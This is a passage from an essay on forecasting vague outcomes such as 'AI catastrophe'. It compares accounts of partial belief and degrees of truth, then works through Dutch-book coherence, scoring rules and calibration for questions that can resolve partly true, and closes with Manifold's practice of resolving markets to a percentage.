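For forecasters, the most important objection is that the merged number can't guide action on its own. By Smith's own advice, someone with Owen's 0.5 may place an ordinary bet at suitable odds, while someone with Marta's 0.5 should not bet at all. Anyone told only "0.5" therefore has to ask where it came from, even if Smith is right that belief has a single strength.

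Keefe thinks there is no uniform attitude to borderline cases. People who know all the facts can reasonably say that they don't know, that the thing neither is nor isn't F, or that it is "F-ish". This is probably true of ordinary conversation, but a resolver can't settle a forecast by calling a disaster "catastrophe-ish".

### Schiffer's two kinds of partial belief

If one number leaves out too much, it is natural to use two. Stephen Schiffer distinguishes standard partial belief, which comes from uncertainty, from vagueness-related partial belief, a kind of ambivalence. Owen has the standard kind and Marta the vagueness-related kind. According to MacFarlane's *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, Schiffer tells the two apart by the rules that rational people follow in combining beliefs of each kind.

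Suppose you are about to toss two fair coins. Your credence is 0.5 that the first will land heads and 0.5 that the second will land tails, so your credence that both will happen should be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Now suppose you have inspected two other coins, one borderline shiny and the other borderline old. You half believe that the first is shiny and half believe that the second is old. MacFarlane finds it perfectly rational to half believe that the first is shiny *and* the second is old, which is a degree of belief of 0.5, not 0.25. The gap grows with more claims. For five unrelated claims at 0.5 each, the probability rule gives about 0.03, while Schiffer's rule still gives 0.5.

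Some researchers have treated the rules of fuzzy logic and probability as competing methods for the same task. Hunter (1985), in *Uncertain Reasoning using Maximum Entropy Inference*, calls fuzzy logic's minimum and maximum rules "really rivals of standard probability theory", and defends probability with a betting argument that goes back to de Finetti. According to this argument, people whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is bound to lose them money.

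The two tossed coins, for example, can land in four ways, and someone who used the minimum rule would have a credence of 0.5 in each. This person would pay 0.50 for each of four bets, 2.00 in total, although only one of them will pay out, and it will pay 1.00. With the shiny coin and the old coin, there are again four combinations (shiny and old, shiny and not old, and so on), but under the minimum rule each is half true. Bets that pay the degree of truth would return 0.50 on each combination, so 2.00 is a fair price for all four. The minimum rule is therefore a serious mistake for credences, but not for payments that the writer has defined by that rule.

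Schiffer's theory becomes harder to apply when a claim is both uncertain and vague. Schiffer requires the standard and vagueness-related beliefs in a claim and in its negation to add up to 1. This works well for a single claim. The forecaster with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has a standard belief of 0.1 that there will be a catastrophe and 0.7 that there won't. The remaining 0.2 is the probability of B, which divides equally into a vagueness-related belief of 0.1 that there will be a catastrophe and 0.1 that there won't.

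For combined claims, MacFarlane shows that the rules implicit in Schiffer's examples can break this requirement. John is unsure how many hairs Frank has and how tall Mary is, and some of the possibilities are borderline:

| Claim | Standard, for | Standard, against | Vagueness-related, for | Vagueness-related, against | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank is bald | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
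| Mary is tall | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Frank is bald and Mary is tall | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.97 |

The missing 0.03 comes from applying the minimum rule to numbers that are already averages. If John instead works out how true the combined claim would be for each pairing of a hair count with a height, and averages only at the end, the two vagueness-related figures come to about 0.31 and 0.19, and the total is 1. A forecaster with a compound question should do the calculation in the same order. This doesn't fix another problem MacFarlane points out, which is that Schiffer's rules share fuzzy logic's problem with linked claims, such as those about two disasters that differ only in their death tolls.

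### Field's low belief in both sides

The philosopher Hartry Field's account gives Marta a different attitude. In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field models a person's degree of belief in a claim as the probability that the claim is *determinately* true, meaning true and not borderline. Marta is certain that B will happen and that B is borderline, so her degree of belief is 0 both in "it was a catastrophe" and in "it was not". Her degree of belief in "it was a catastrophe or it was not" is still 1, because this is a truth of classical logic.

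On this account, vagueness makes a person's beliefs in a claim and its negation add up to less than 1. Owen's beliefs are 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 1. The forecaster with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has beliefs of 0.1 in the claim and 0.7 in its negation, which add up to 0.8. The missing 0.2 is the probability of B.

Field mentions that one could also write a person's attitude as an interval. It would start at the degree of belief in the claim and end at 1 minus the degree of belief in its negation. Here are the three accounts side by side:

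| | Owen | Marta | Forecaster with 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith: one credence in "catastrophe" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Schiffer: standard belief in "catastrophe" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Schiffer: vagueness-related belief in "catastrophe" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Field: interval for "catastrophe" | 0.5 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.3 |

The last interval runs from the probability of a yes under a strict reading of "catastrophe" to the probability under a lenient one.

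Field takes this approach because he thinks some questions are not worth speculating about. We may never be able to discover what the inside of a black hole is like, but a guess about it is still right or wrong. By contrast, once we know everything about a moderately rich man's money, it seems misguided even to guess whether he is "really" rich. Field captures this well by having Marta lean neither way. She also avoids the awkward half-belief in a logical truth that she has on Smith's view.

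But the account leaves out too much to settle forecasts. Like a single middle truth value, it treats all borderline disasters alike, giving each an interval from 0 to 1 if the forecaster is certain of it and certain that it is borderline. A published range such as "10 to 30 per cent" is also ambiguous, because many forecasters give ranges when their evidence is too thin for an exact probability. Field considers a similar worry about people whose beliefs are best represented by a set of probabilities, and answers that the lowest values in such a set follow different mathematical laws. That is a good answer in theory, but someone who sees one range in a newspaper cannot check which laws it follows.

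### Uncertainty about the degree itself

So far Marta has known that B is a catastrophe to degree 0.5. MacFarlane's fuzzy epistemicism combines degrees of truth with uncertainty about what those degrees are. Suppose Marta thinks B's degree is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.75. Her expected degree of truth is still 0.5, but she could now find out which degree is correct. The view could also accommodate Bob and Cam, who could assign different probabilities to the possible degrees.

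It is doubtful that there is a correct degree to be uncertain about. If fuzzy plurivaluationism is right, many degrees are admissible and no hidden fact picks out one of them. But when a question has no published rule, a forecaster can still be uncertain which degree the resolver will announce. This is an ordinary credence about what a person will do, and learning more can be worth money. Suppose Marta holds 10,000 contracts that each pay $1 times the announced degree, and she thinks 0.25 and 0.75 are equally likely. She expects $5,000, so she turns down an offer of $4,000 for them. If she could learn the resolver's view before deciding, she would sell at 0.25 and keep the contracts at 0.75, for an average of (4,000 + 7,500) / 2 = $5,750. The information is therefore worth $750 to her, even though she is already certain how the event itself will turn out.

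### When one number is enough

A merged number is harmless if someone's gain or loss changes linearly with the degree of truth. If *t* is the degree of truth and the payment is *a* + *bt*, the expected payment is *a* + *b*E[*t*], where E[*t*] is the expected degree of truth, however the probabilities are spread. A trader who cares only about the average payment should value a contract that pays *t* dollars at $0.50 under either Owen's forecast or Marta's.

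This condition is easy to break because degrees of truth seldom rise linearly with deaths. Anyone who cares about how many people die therefore needs more than the merged number.

It also misleads anyone whose decision depends on a threshold. Suppose a compensation fund pays out only if the official degree is at least 0.4. On Marta's forecast the fund will certainly pay, while on Owen's the chance is 0.5. If the fund raises the threshold to 0.6, it certainly won't pay on Marta's forecast, and the chance on Owen's is still 0.5.

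Risk aversion also breaks the condition. With 10,000 contracts, Marta expects to receive exactly $5,000, while Owen expects an even chance of nothing or $10,000. Economists often represent risk aversion by giving money a value that grows more slowly than the amount, such as its square root. The square root of 10,000 is 100, so Owen's gamble has an average value of 50, the same as a guaranteed $2,500. For a trader with these preferences, the contracts are worth twice as much on Marta's forecast as on Owen's.

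Further evidence about the world may be valuable to only one of the forecasters. Suppose the hospital group can prevent its whole loss by spending $8 million on defences. The expected loss is $10 million on either forecast, so the managers should spend the money if they can learn nothing more. Now suppose someone could tell them the outcome in advance. If they accept Owen's forecast, they have an even chance of hearing "A" and saving the $8 million, so the information is worth $4 million. If they accept Marta's, the information is worth nothing because they already know the outcome.

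*Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision*, a reply to Smith in the journal *Erkenntnis*, draws a stronger conclusion from such divergences. It argues that the two kinds of belief should not be merged at all, because two rational people with identical preferences and the same merged degree of belief can make different decisions. Smith could answer that the choices in the hospital example come from different probabilities for A, B and C, which the theory keeps and any decision-maker may use. That answer would save the theory as an account of what belief is, but it would not help the hospital's managers if a forecaster had sent them only the merged number.

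### Reading a published "30 per cent"

If a forecaster who puts AI catastrophe at 30 per cent learned every fact about the period, including every death, the number would go to 0 or 1 if it were a pure credence and stay at 0.3 if it were a pure degree of truth. If the forecaster learned nothing new about the world but the question's author adopted a stricter meaning of "catastrophe", a change in the number would show that it depends partly on what the word means.

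Four forecasts that all come to 0.3 illustrate why both tests are necessary. In this example, the stricter rule halves every degree of truth between 0 and 1. On the yes-or-no question, it instead stops counting B as a catastrophe.

| What the forecaster expects | Number once every fact is known | Number under the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| A with probability 0.7, C with 0.3 | 0 or 1 | 0.3 |
| Certainly a disaster that is a catastrophe to degree 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
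| A with probability 0.4, B with 0.6 | 0 or 0.5 | 0.15 |
| A with probability 0.7, B with 0.2, C with 0.1, on a yes-or-no question that counts B | 0 or 1 | 0.1 |

The last forecast passes for a pure credence on the facts alone, yet two thirds of it depends on how the question treats B.

If the question has a precise threshold, such as the death of a tenth of humanity within five years, an answer of 30 per cent is a credence that events will pass it. An average of 30 per cent could mix all four kinds of forecast if the survey let each person decide what "catastrophe" means. Separating them would require going back to the respondents and asking how likely they thought particular outcomes were.

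## Pricing and scoring a forecast that can come partly true

Suppose a catastrophe question resolves at a degree of truth, *v*, given by a published membership function, with *v* equal to 0 in outcome A, 0.5 in B and 1 in C. Traders then need to know what a contract on the question is worth, and the platform needs a way to score forecasts against a fractional outcome.

### The fair price of a graded contract

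In *Betting on Fuzzy and Many-valued Propositions*, Milne (2009) extends ordinary bets to claims that can be partly true. A bettor who takes a bet at price *p* with stake *S* gains (*v* − *p*)*S*, where *v* is the claim's degree of truth, so the bettor receives more the truer the claim is. Someone who buys 100 one-dollar contracts at $0.30 each loses $30 in A (*v* = 0), gains $20 in B (*v* = 0.5) and gains $70 in C (*v* = 1).

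The expected gain on each contract is E[*v*] − *p*, which is zero when the price equals the expected degree of truth. For the forecaster who gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the expected degree is 0.2, so the fair price is $0.20. "Fair" here means only that neither buyer nor seller expects to profit, and it ignores risk aversion.

Gil Sanchez, Gyenis and Wroński (2022), in *Nonclassical Probability, Convex Hulls, and Dutch Books*, criticise the assumption, common among philosophers, that a person's credence in a claim is also their fair price for a bet on it. If a claim can be half true, the expected profit depends on how likely half-truth is, which a single credence does not specify. They instead use a separate credence for each truth value. The fair price is then the credence that the claim is true plus half the credence that it is half true. For the same forecaster,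 that is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.20 again. A trader who starts from the probabilities of A, B and C already has the information needed to work out the price, without deciding whether 0.20 is also a credence in "catastrophe".

### Prices that avoid a sure loss

Suppose a bettor announces prices for several contracts and will buy or sell any number of each at those prices. A Dutch book is a set of trades that loses the bettor money in every possible outcome. De Finetti proved that prices for yes-or-no contracts are safe from Dutch books exactly when they obey the laws of probability. Paris gave a more general proof that covers several non-classical logics in *A note on the Dutch Book method* (2001). Daniele Mundici extended the result to Łukasiewicz's infinite-valued logic in 2006, and he and Jan Kühr extended it to a wider class of graded logics in 2007.

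By the general theorem, prices are safe exactly when they lie in the closed convex hull of the possible valuations, where a valuation is the list of payouts on all the contracts in one possible outcome. The convex hull contains every weighted average of the valuations, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The closed convex hull also includes the limits of such averages. With finitely many outcomes, the limits add nothing new, and prices are safe exactly when some set of probabilities for the outcomes makes every price an expected degree of truth.

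Two contracts are enough to show why. One pays the degree of truth of "AI caused a catastrophe". The other pays the degree of truth of "AI caused a serious disaster", which is fully true in both B and C.

| Outcome | Payout on "catastrophe" | Payout on "serious disaster" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

On a graph with one payout on each axis, the three valuations are the corners of a triangle, and their convex hull is the filled triangle. Flaminio and Ugolini (2023), in *Encoding de Finetti's Coherence within Łukasiewicz Logic and MV-algebras*, find a triangle with the same corners for two ways of joining a pair of graded claims with "or".

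Let *c* be the bettor's price for "catastrophe" and *s* the price for "serious disaster". If these prices are weighted averages of the payouts, the weights on A, B and C must be

*w*<sub>A</sub> = 1 − *s*, *w*<sub>B</sub> = 2(*s* − *c*), *w*<sub>C</sub> = 2*c* − *s*.

They always add up to 1, so the prices lie in the triangle exactly when none of the three is negative.

If none of these weights is negative, we can use them to average the gains from any set of trades over the outcomes. The average payout on each contract equals its price, so the average gain is zero. A set of trades that lost money in every outcome would have a negative average gain, so no such set exists.

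If one of the weights is negative, there is a Dutch book:

- If *s* is more than 1, the bettor buys a "serious disaster" contract for more than it can ever pay.
- If *c* is more than *s*, the bettor buys "catastrophe" and sells "serious disaster". This costs *c* − *s*, and "catastrophe" never pays more than "serious disaster".
- If *s* is more than 2*c*, the bettor buys one "serious disaster" contract and sells two "catastrophe" contracts. This costs *s* − 2*c*, and one "serious disaster" contract never pays more than two "catastrophe" contracts.

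For example, a bettor who prices "catastrophe" at 0.20 and "serious disaster" at 0.50 makes the third mistake:

| Trade | Gain in A | Gain in B | Gain in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys one "serious disaster" at 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Sells two "catastrophe" at 0.20 each | +0.40 | −0.60 | −1.60 |
| Total | −0.10 | −0.10 | −1.10 |

Someone used to yes-or-no questions could easily choose these prices. The prices would be safe if B counted as a plain "no" on the catastrophe question, because they would match probabilities of 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. With those probabilities, the graded contract is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.35, but the bettor has priced it as if B paid nothing.

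The general proof is similar. Steeger's *Betting on Quantum Objects* (2017) uses the same averaging argument for prices inside the hull. For prices outside it, the paper uses a standard theorem that a flat surface can separate a point from a closed convex set, and the direction of that surface gives the losing trades. For ordinary two-valued claims, *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) derives the losing trades from the gap between the prices and a point in the hull. That method also works here. The point in the triangle nearest to (0.20, 0.50) is (0.24, 0.48), so the gaps are −0.04 and +0.02. Their ratio is −2 to 1, which means selling two "catastrophe" contracts for every "serious disaster" contract bought.

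Prices that avoid a sure loss can still expose a trader to a possible loss with no chance of a gain. Marta is certain of B, so her fair prices are 0.50 and 1.00, at a corner of the triangle. If she buys "serious disaster" at 1.00, she can at best break even, and in A she loses the whole dollar. Flaminio (2021), in *Three characterizations of strict coherence on infinite-valued events*, studies a stricter standard, under which any set of trades that could lose money must also be able to make money. For claims in Łukasiewicz's logic, the paper shows that prices meet this standard exactly when they lie in the interior of the safe region, not on its edges or corners.

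### Prices for compound claims

If traders can also bet on compound claims, which prices are safe depends partly on the rules for "and" and "or". In all three fuzzy systems described earlier, the prices of "P and Q" and "P or Q" must add up to the price of P plus the price of Q. In the hospital attack, the separate claims had degrees of 0.6 and 0.5, which add up to 1.1. The degrees of the two compound claims have the same total under each set of rules: 0.5 + 0.6 under the minimum rules, 0.3 + 0.8 under the product rules and 0.1 + 1 under Łukasiewicz's. *A Dutch Book theorem for partial subjective probability* (Negri, 2018) shows how to build a Dutch book against a bettor who breaks this law when contracts are two-valued. The same trades work in these fuzzy systems because the payouts still cancel.

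Other laws depend on the system. In ordinary probability, the price of "a catastrophe occurred" (P) equals the price of "a catastrophe occurred and AI caused it" (P and Q) plus the price of "a catastrophe occurred and AI did not cause it" (P and not Q). Under the minimum rule, that sum can be too high. Gil Sanchez and colleagues correct it by subtracting the price of the contradiction "P and not P and Q and not Q", which can be partly true under this rule. For the hospital attack, this gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6, which is the price of "a catastrophe occurred".

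They also describe a bettor who breaks this corrected law by pricing P at 1/3, "P and Q" and "P and not Q" at 1/4 each, and the contradiction at 1/12. The law requires a price of 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/12 = 5/12 for P. If the bettor sells twelve contracts on P and twelve on the contradiction for a total of $5, and buys twelve on each of the other two for a total of $6, the bettor always loses $1, because the payouts cancel in all nine combinations of the three truth values for P and Q.

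Few traders would notice such mistakes by eye, but a platform could check for them automatically. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) shows that linear algebra can determine whether a set of prices for claims in Łukasiewicz's logic is safe.

The theorem doesn't depend on a degree theory of truth. Bradley (2017), in *Nonclassical Probability and Convex Hulls*, applies the same approach to supervaluationism. In B, supervaluationist contracts on "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" would both pay nothing, since neither claim is true on every sharpening. The forecaster with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would price "catastrophe" at 0.10 and "no catastrophe" at 0.70, and would be safe from a sure loss even though the prices add up to only 0.80.

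Bradley adds that arguments about accuracy also lead to the convex hull. The bettor who priced the two contracts at 0.20 and 0.50 illustrates this too. If we measure inaccuracy by adding the squared differences between prices and payouts, the nearest point in the triangle is more accurate whatever happens:

| Outcome | Inaccuracy of 0.20 and 0.50 | Inaccuracy of 0.24 and 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.290 | 0.288 |
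| B | 0.340 | 0.338 |
| C | 0.890 | 0.848 |

### The Brier score with a fractional outcome

The same squared difference, known as the Brier score, can score a single forecast. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Brier (1950) with the first attempt to devise a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. For a graded question, the platform replaces the usual 0 or 1 with the degree *v*, so a forecast of *p* scores (*p* − *v*)².

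This score rewards an honest statement of the expected degree. Write *m* for the forecaster's expected degree and *r* for the number they report. The score they should expect is

E[(*r* − *v*)²] = (*r* − *m*)² + E[(*v* − *m*)²].

The last term is the variance of *v*, which doesn't depend on the report, so the best report is *r* = *m*. For the forecaster with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, *m* is 0.2 and the variance is 0.11. An honest report therefore has an expected score of 0.11. Reporting 0.1 or 0.3 raises this to 0.12, and reporting 0 raises it to 0.15.

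Squaring the distance between *p* and *v* matters as much here as it does for yes-or-no questions. The plain distance is easier to explain, but under it the same forecaster would expect a score of 0.28 from honestly reporting 0.2 and a better, lower score of 0.20 from reporting 0. Anyone who thought A more likely than not would do best to report 0, whatever they believed about B and C.

### Treating the degree as a chance of yes

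There is another way to score a fractional outcome, which requires little change to software built for yes-or-no questions. The platform can treat a question that resolves at *v* as a yes with weight *v* and a no with weight 1 − *v*, and average the two Brier scores. Multiplying out gives

*v*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *v*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*vp* + *v* = (*p* − *v*)² + *v*(1 − *v*).

The extra term, *v*(1 − *v*), is the same for everyone who answers the question. Both methods therefore rank the forecasters on a question in the same order, and both reward an honest expected degree. But the second method charges even a perfect forecaster *v*(1 − *v*). If B happens, the scores are:

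| Forecast | Degree as the outcome | Degree as a chance of yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.34 |

The penalty makes comparisons unfair when forecasters answer different questions. Suppose one forecaster answers ten questions that all resolve at 0.5, and says 0.5 each time. Another answers ten that all resolve yes, and says 0.7 each time. If the platform treats degrees as chances, the first forecaster averages 0.25 and the second 0.09, so the first looks much worse despite being exactly right every time. With (*p* − *v*)², the averages are 0 and 0.09.

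The penalty makes sense when the outcome is a matter of real chance. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting when a language model will succeed at a task, points out that someone who always forecasts the true success rate *q* still gets a Brier score of *q*(1 − *q*). The penalty measures this person's ignorance of which tasks the model will get right. When B happens, a forecaster who said 0.5 because they foresaw B has no such ignorance. Treating a degree of truth as a chance of yes therefore builds the confusion between truth and belief into the score. The method would suit a platform that settled borderline cases by lottery, with a probability *v* of yes, because forecasters would face a real chance.

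### The logarithmic score

Some platforms use the logarithmic score instead, which is −ln *p* if the answer is yes and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is no. Waghmare and Ziegel give Good Judgment Open as an example of a forecasting site that uses the Brier score, and Metaculus as one that uses the logarithmic score. For a degree *v*, the weighted average of the two logarithmic scores is

−*v* ln *p* − (1 − *v*) ln(1 − *p*) = *D* + *H*,

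where

*D* = *v* ln(*v*/*p*) + (1 − *v*) ln((1 − *v*)/(1 − *p*)) and *H* = −*v* ln *v* − (1 − *v*) ln(1 − *v*).

If *v* is 0 or 1, any term that multiplies a logarithm by zero counts as zero. *D* measures how far the forecast is from the degree, and is zero only when they are equal. *H* depends only on *v*, so it plays the same role as *v*(1 − *v*) in the Brier score. Waghmare and Ziegel show that every proper scoring rule splits into a divergence like *D* and an entropy like *H*.

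If B happens, *H* is ln 2, or about 0.69. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.69 with the weighted average and 0 with *D* alone, while a forecast of 0.8 scores about 0.92 and 0.22. A platform that wants a perfect forecast to score 0 can use *D*. The weighted average is linear in *v*, so a forecaster can find its expected value by replacing *v* with *m*. The best report is therefore again the expected degree, and subtracting *H* doesn't change that.

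The two scores can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasts differently. Suppose a question resolves at 0.1 after forecasts of 0.01 and 0.2. The squared differences are 0.0081 and 0.01, so the first forecast does better on the squared score. But *D* is about 0.14 for the first and 0.04 for the second, because the logarithmic score penalizes a forecast that is ten times too low more than one that is twice too high.

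The logarithmic score has no limit on its penalty for forecasts of 0 or 1. A forecaster who said 0 gets an infinitely bad score even if the question resolves at 0.01, whereas the squared difference is only 0.0001. Graded questions make this more likely, because a minor disaster that would have resolved no on a yes-or-no question can now resolve slightly above 0.

Setting a minimum probability for the logarithmic score avoids infinite penalties but can make the score improper. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, shows this for a score that treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.0005 does slightly better by reporting 0, because the penalty for a yes stays the same and the score for a no improves. The Brier score doesn't need a minimum, which is an advantage for questions about unlikely catastrophes.

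### What a single number hides

None of these scores can tell Owen from Marta, because both report 0.5. If B happens, both get a squared difference of 0.

To separate them, the platform has to ask for a probability distribution over the possible degrees, and score that. One suitable score is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Write *F*(*x*) for the forecaster's probability that the degree will be *x* or less. For degrees from 0 to 1,

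CRPS = ∫₀¹ (*F*(*x*) − **1**{*v* ≤ *x*})² d*x*,

where **1**{*v* ≤ *x*} is 1 if the actual degree is *x* or less, and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

For Owen, *F*(*x*) is 0.5 at every *x* from 0 up to 1, because he puts half his probability at 0 and the rest at 1. If B happens, the indicator is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from there on. Owen is therefore wrong by 0.5 at every point, and his CRPS is 0.5² = 0.25. Marta's *F*(*x*) jumps from 0 to 1 exactly where the indicator does, so her CRPS is 0. In the other outcomes, her certainty counts against her:

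| Outcome | Squared difference, Owen | Squared difference, Marta | CRPS, Owen | CRPS, Marta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Waghmare and Ziegel give an equivalent formula that is often easier to use. If *X* and *X*′ are independent draws from the forecaster's distribution, the CRPS is E|*X* − *v*| − ½E|*X* − *X*′|. When B happens, both of Owen's possible degrees are 0.5 away from *v*, so the first term is 0.5. Two draws from his distribution differ by 1 half the time, so the second term is 0.25, and the CRPS is again 0.25.

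The CRPS is strictly proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting their whole distribution honestly. It also suits forecasts like these, which put lumps of probability on 0, 0.5 and 1. A logarithmic score over a continuous range would require a smooth density, but *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (2026) notes that the CRPS doesn't.

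Another advantage is that the CRPS gives credit for near misses. Suppose C happens and two forecasters had both given it a probability of 0.2. One put the other 0.8 on A, and the other put it on B. If A, B and C were treated as separate labels, both forecasters would get the same logarithmic score and the same Brier score. The first forecaster's CRPS would be 0.64 and the second's 0.32, because B is closer to C than A is. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) describes the same property in the ranked probability score, a version of the CRPS for ordered categories.

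### A ladder of threshold questions

Any graded question is equivalent to an average of threshold questions. Suppose a platform asks, for every number *t* from 0 to 1, whether *v* will be greater than *t*. If *v* turns out to be 0.5, the answer is yes for every *t* below 0.5 and no for the rest. The share of questions that resolve yes is therefore exactly *v*, or in symbols

*v* = ∫₀¹ **1**{*v* > *t*} d*t*.

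Taking the expected value of both sides gives

E[*v*] = ∫₀¹ P(*v* > *t*) d*t*.

So the expected degree equals the average, over all thresholds, of the probability that *v* will exceed the threshold. Owen gives a probability of 0.5 at every threshold below 1, for an average of 0.5. Marta gives 1 at thresholds below 0.5 and 0 at the rest, which also averages 0.5. The forecaster with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gives 0.3 at thresholds below 0.5 and 0.1 at the rest, for an average of 0.2.

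Anyone who knows the probabilities at every threshold can calculate the expected degree, but the expected degree doesn't determine the probabilities. In practice, a few threshold questions approximate the degree *v* closely enough. With ten thresholds at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, the share that resolve yes is always within 0.05 of *v*.

If the degree depends only on deaths, the ladder can ask about deaths directly. With the first logarithmic function from earlier, which rises from 0 at a hundred deaths to 1 at a million, a degree above 0.5 means more than ten thousand deaths. A forecaster could answer the whole ladder without using the word "catastrophe", and other people could then apply whatever membership function they preferred. Suppose the forecaster gives these probabilities:

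| Deaths from AI exceed | Probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 0.06 |
| 1 million | 0.04 |
| 10 million | 0.02 |

On the first function, each tenfold increase from a hundred to a million deaths covers a quarter of the scale. If the probability falls evenly between neighbouring lines of the table, the averages for the four steps are 0.25, 0.15, 0.08 and 0.05, and the expected degree is about 0.13. If the end points are instead a thousand and ten million, and the forecaster's beliefs stay the same, the averages are 0.15, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.03, and the expected degree is about 0.08.

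The ladder also explains why the CRPS scores Owen and Marta differently. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that the CRPS is the Brier score added up over all the thresholds. When B happens, Owen's probability is 0.5 too low at every threshold below 0.5 and 0.5 too high at every threshold above it. The CRPS squares these errors before averaging them, which gives 0.25. A score based only on the expected degree averages the errors first, so they cancel.

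Inconsistent prices can cancel in the same way. Gil Sanchez and colleagues suggest separate yes-or-no bets on each truth value, and describe a bettor who gives a probability of 0.75 that P is fully true but only 0.50 that "P or not P" is fully true. Under the minimum system's rules, "P or not P" is fully true whenever P is, so the second probability should be at least as high as the first. If the bettor buys the first bet at 0.75 and sells the second at 0.50, they lose 0.25 when P is fully or half true, and 1.25 when P is false. Yet the bettor would price ordinary graded contracts on both claims at 0.75, and those prices don't expose them to a sure loss.

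### Calibration charts

A calibration chart shows whether a forecaster's numbers are too high or too low on average. For yes-or-no questions, it groups similar forecasts, such as all those near 0.3, and plots the share of those questions that resolved yes. A well-calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal, where the share equals the forecast. For graded questions, the chart should instead plot the average degree to which the questions resolved true. If a forecaster reports accurate expected degrees, that average should be about 0.3 for forecasts of 0.3.

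Such a point no longer means that something happened 30 per cent of the time. Ten forecasts of 0.5 will lie on the diagonal if five questions resolve at 0 and five at 1, or if all ten resolve at 0.5. Within a group of identical forecasts, the average of (*p* − *v*)² is

(*p* − average *v*)² + variance of *v*.

The chart shows only the first term, which is 0 in both cases. The variance is 0.25 in the first case and 0 in the second.

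The usual error bars are also too wide for questions that can come partly true. For 100 independent yes-or-no questions with forecasts of 0.5, the average resolution has a standard error of 0.05, so an average of 0.46 could easily be due to chance. If the questions instead resolve to degrees of truth with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is only 0.01, and an average of 0.46 is strong evidence that the forecasts were too high.

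If a platform kept the old calibration chart and left out every question that resolved at a fraction, honest forecasters would look badly calibrated. Suppose each of many similar questions has a 0.7 chance of resolving at 0, a 0.2 chance of resolving at 0.5 and a 0.1 chance of resolving at 1, and a forecaster correctly reports the expected value, 0.2, every time. Once the questions that resolved at 0.5 are removed, only 0.1/0.8, or 12.5 per cent, of the rest resolve at 1, so the forecasts look too high. Rounding each degree to 0 or 1 causes a similar error. If a forecaster correctly predicts 0.6 for a series of disasters that all resolve at 0.6, rounding turns every one into a yes, and the forecasts look much too low.

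If forecasters answer a ladder, the platform can go back to ordinary yes-or-no charts, with a separate chart for each threshold. Suppose Owen answers many questions that all turn out like B. For each, he gives a 50 per cent chance that the degree will exceed 0.25 and the same chance that it will exceed 0.75. The degree always exceeds 0.25 and never exceeds 0.75. Both errors are obvious on separate charts, but on a combined chart he looks perfectly calibrated because half of his 50 per cent forecasts come true.

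## Resolving a question when the event partly happened

If a question has a published membership function, the resolver only has to look up the outcome's degree of truth. Few questions have one. More often, the writer expected a clear yes or no, the event turned out to be neither, and the resolver has to decide what to do after people have placed their bets. Some platforms let the resolver announce a number between 0 and 1. That number may be a degree of truth, but resolvers also use fractions to record probabilities or market prices, or to show that they don't know the answer.

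### Resolving to a percentage

Manifold is a prediction market where people bet play money (M$). Anyone can create a question, and the creator also resolves it. According to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, the creator can choose yes, no, a percentage, or "N/A", which voids the question. A yes share pays M$1 if the question resolves yes and nothing if it resolves no, and a no share does the reverse. If the question resolves at 30 per cent, a yes share pays M$0.30 and a no share pays M$0.70. The two together still pay M$1, so the percentage only changes how that total is divided.

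Two people who bet on the same side can therefore end up with one gaining and the other losing. If a question resolves at 75 per cent, someone who bought yes shares at 0.40 gains 0.35 on each, while someone who bought them at 0.90 loses 0.15. The arithmetic is the same as for the graded contracts described earlier, but here the creator chooses the percentage after the event.

Daniel Reeves argues in *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* that creators should resolve questions to a percentage more often and void them only as a last resort. For an event that partly happened, he suggests a ruling such as "this counts as 75% YES". Voiding reverses every trade, so people who correctly predicted a price movement and sold lose their profits. Traders who think a question is likely to be voided also have less reason to work on making its price accurate. Voiding makes cheating easy too. In Reeves's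 example, a creator asks whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and bets everything on yes. If no aliens come, the creator starts a debate about what "aliens" meant and then proposes, in the name of fairness, to give everyone their money back.

Outcome B shows the advantage of partial resolution over voiding. Suppose one trader bought a yes share in "AI will cause a catastrophe" at 0.20 and another bought one at 0.80. If the creator voids the question, both get their money back, although the first judged the danger much better than the second. If the creator resolves it at 0.5, the first gains 0.30 and the second loses 0.30.

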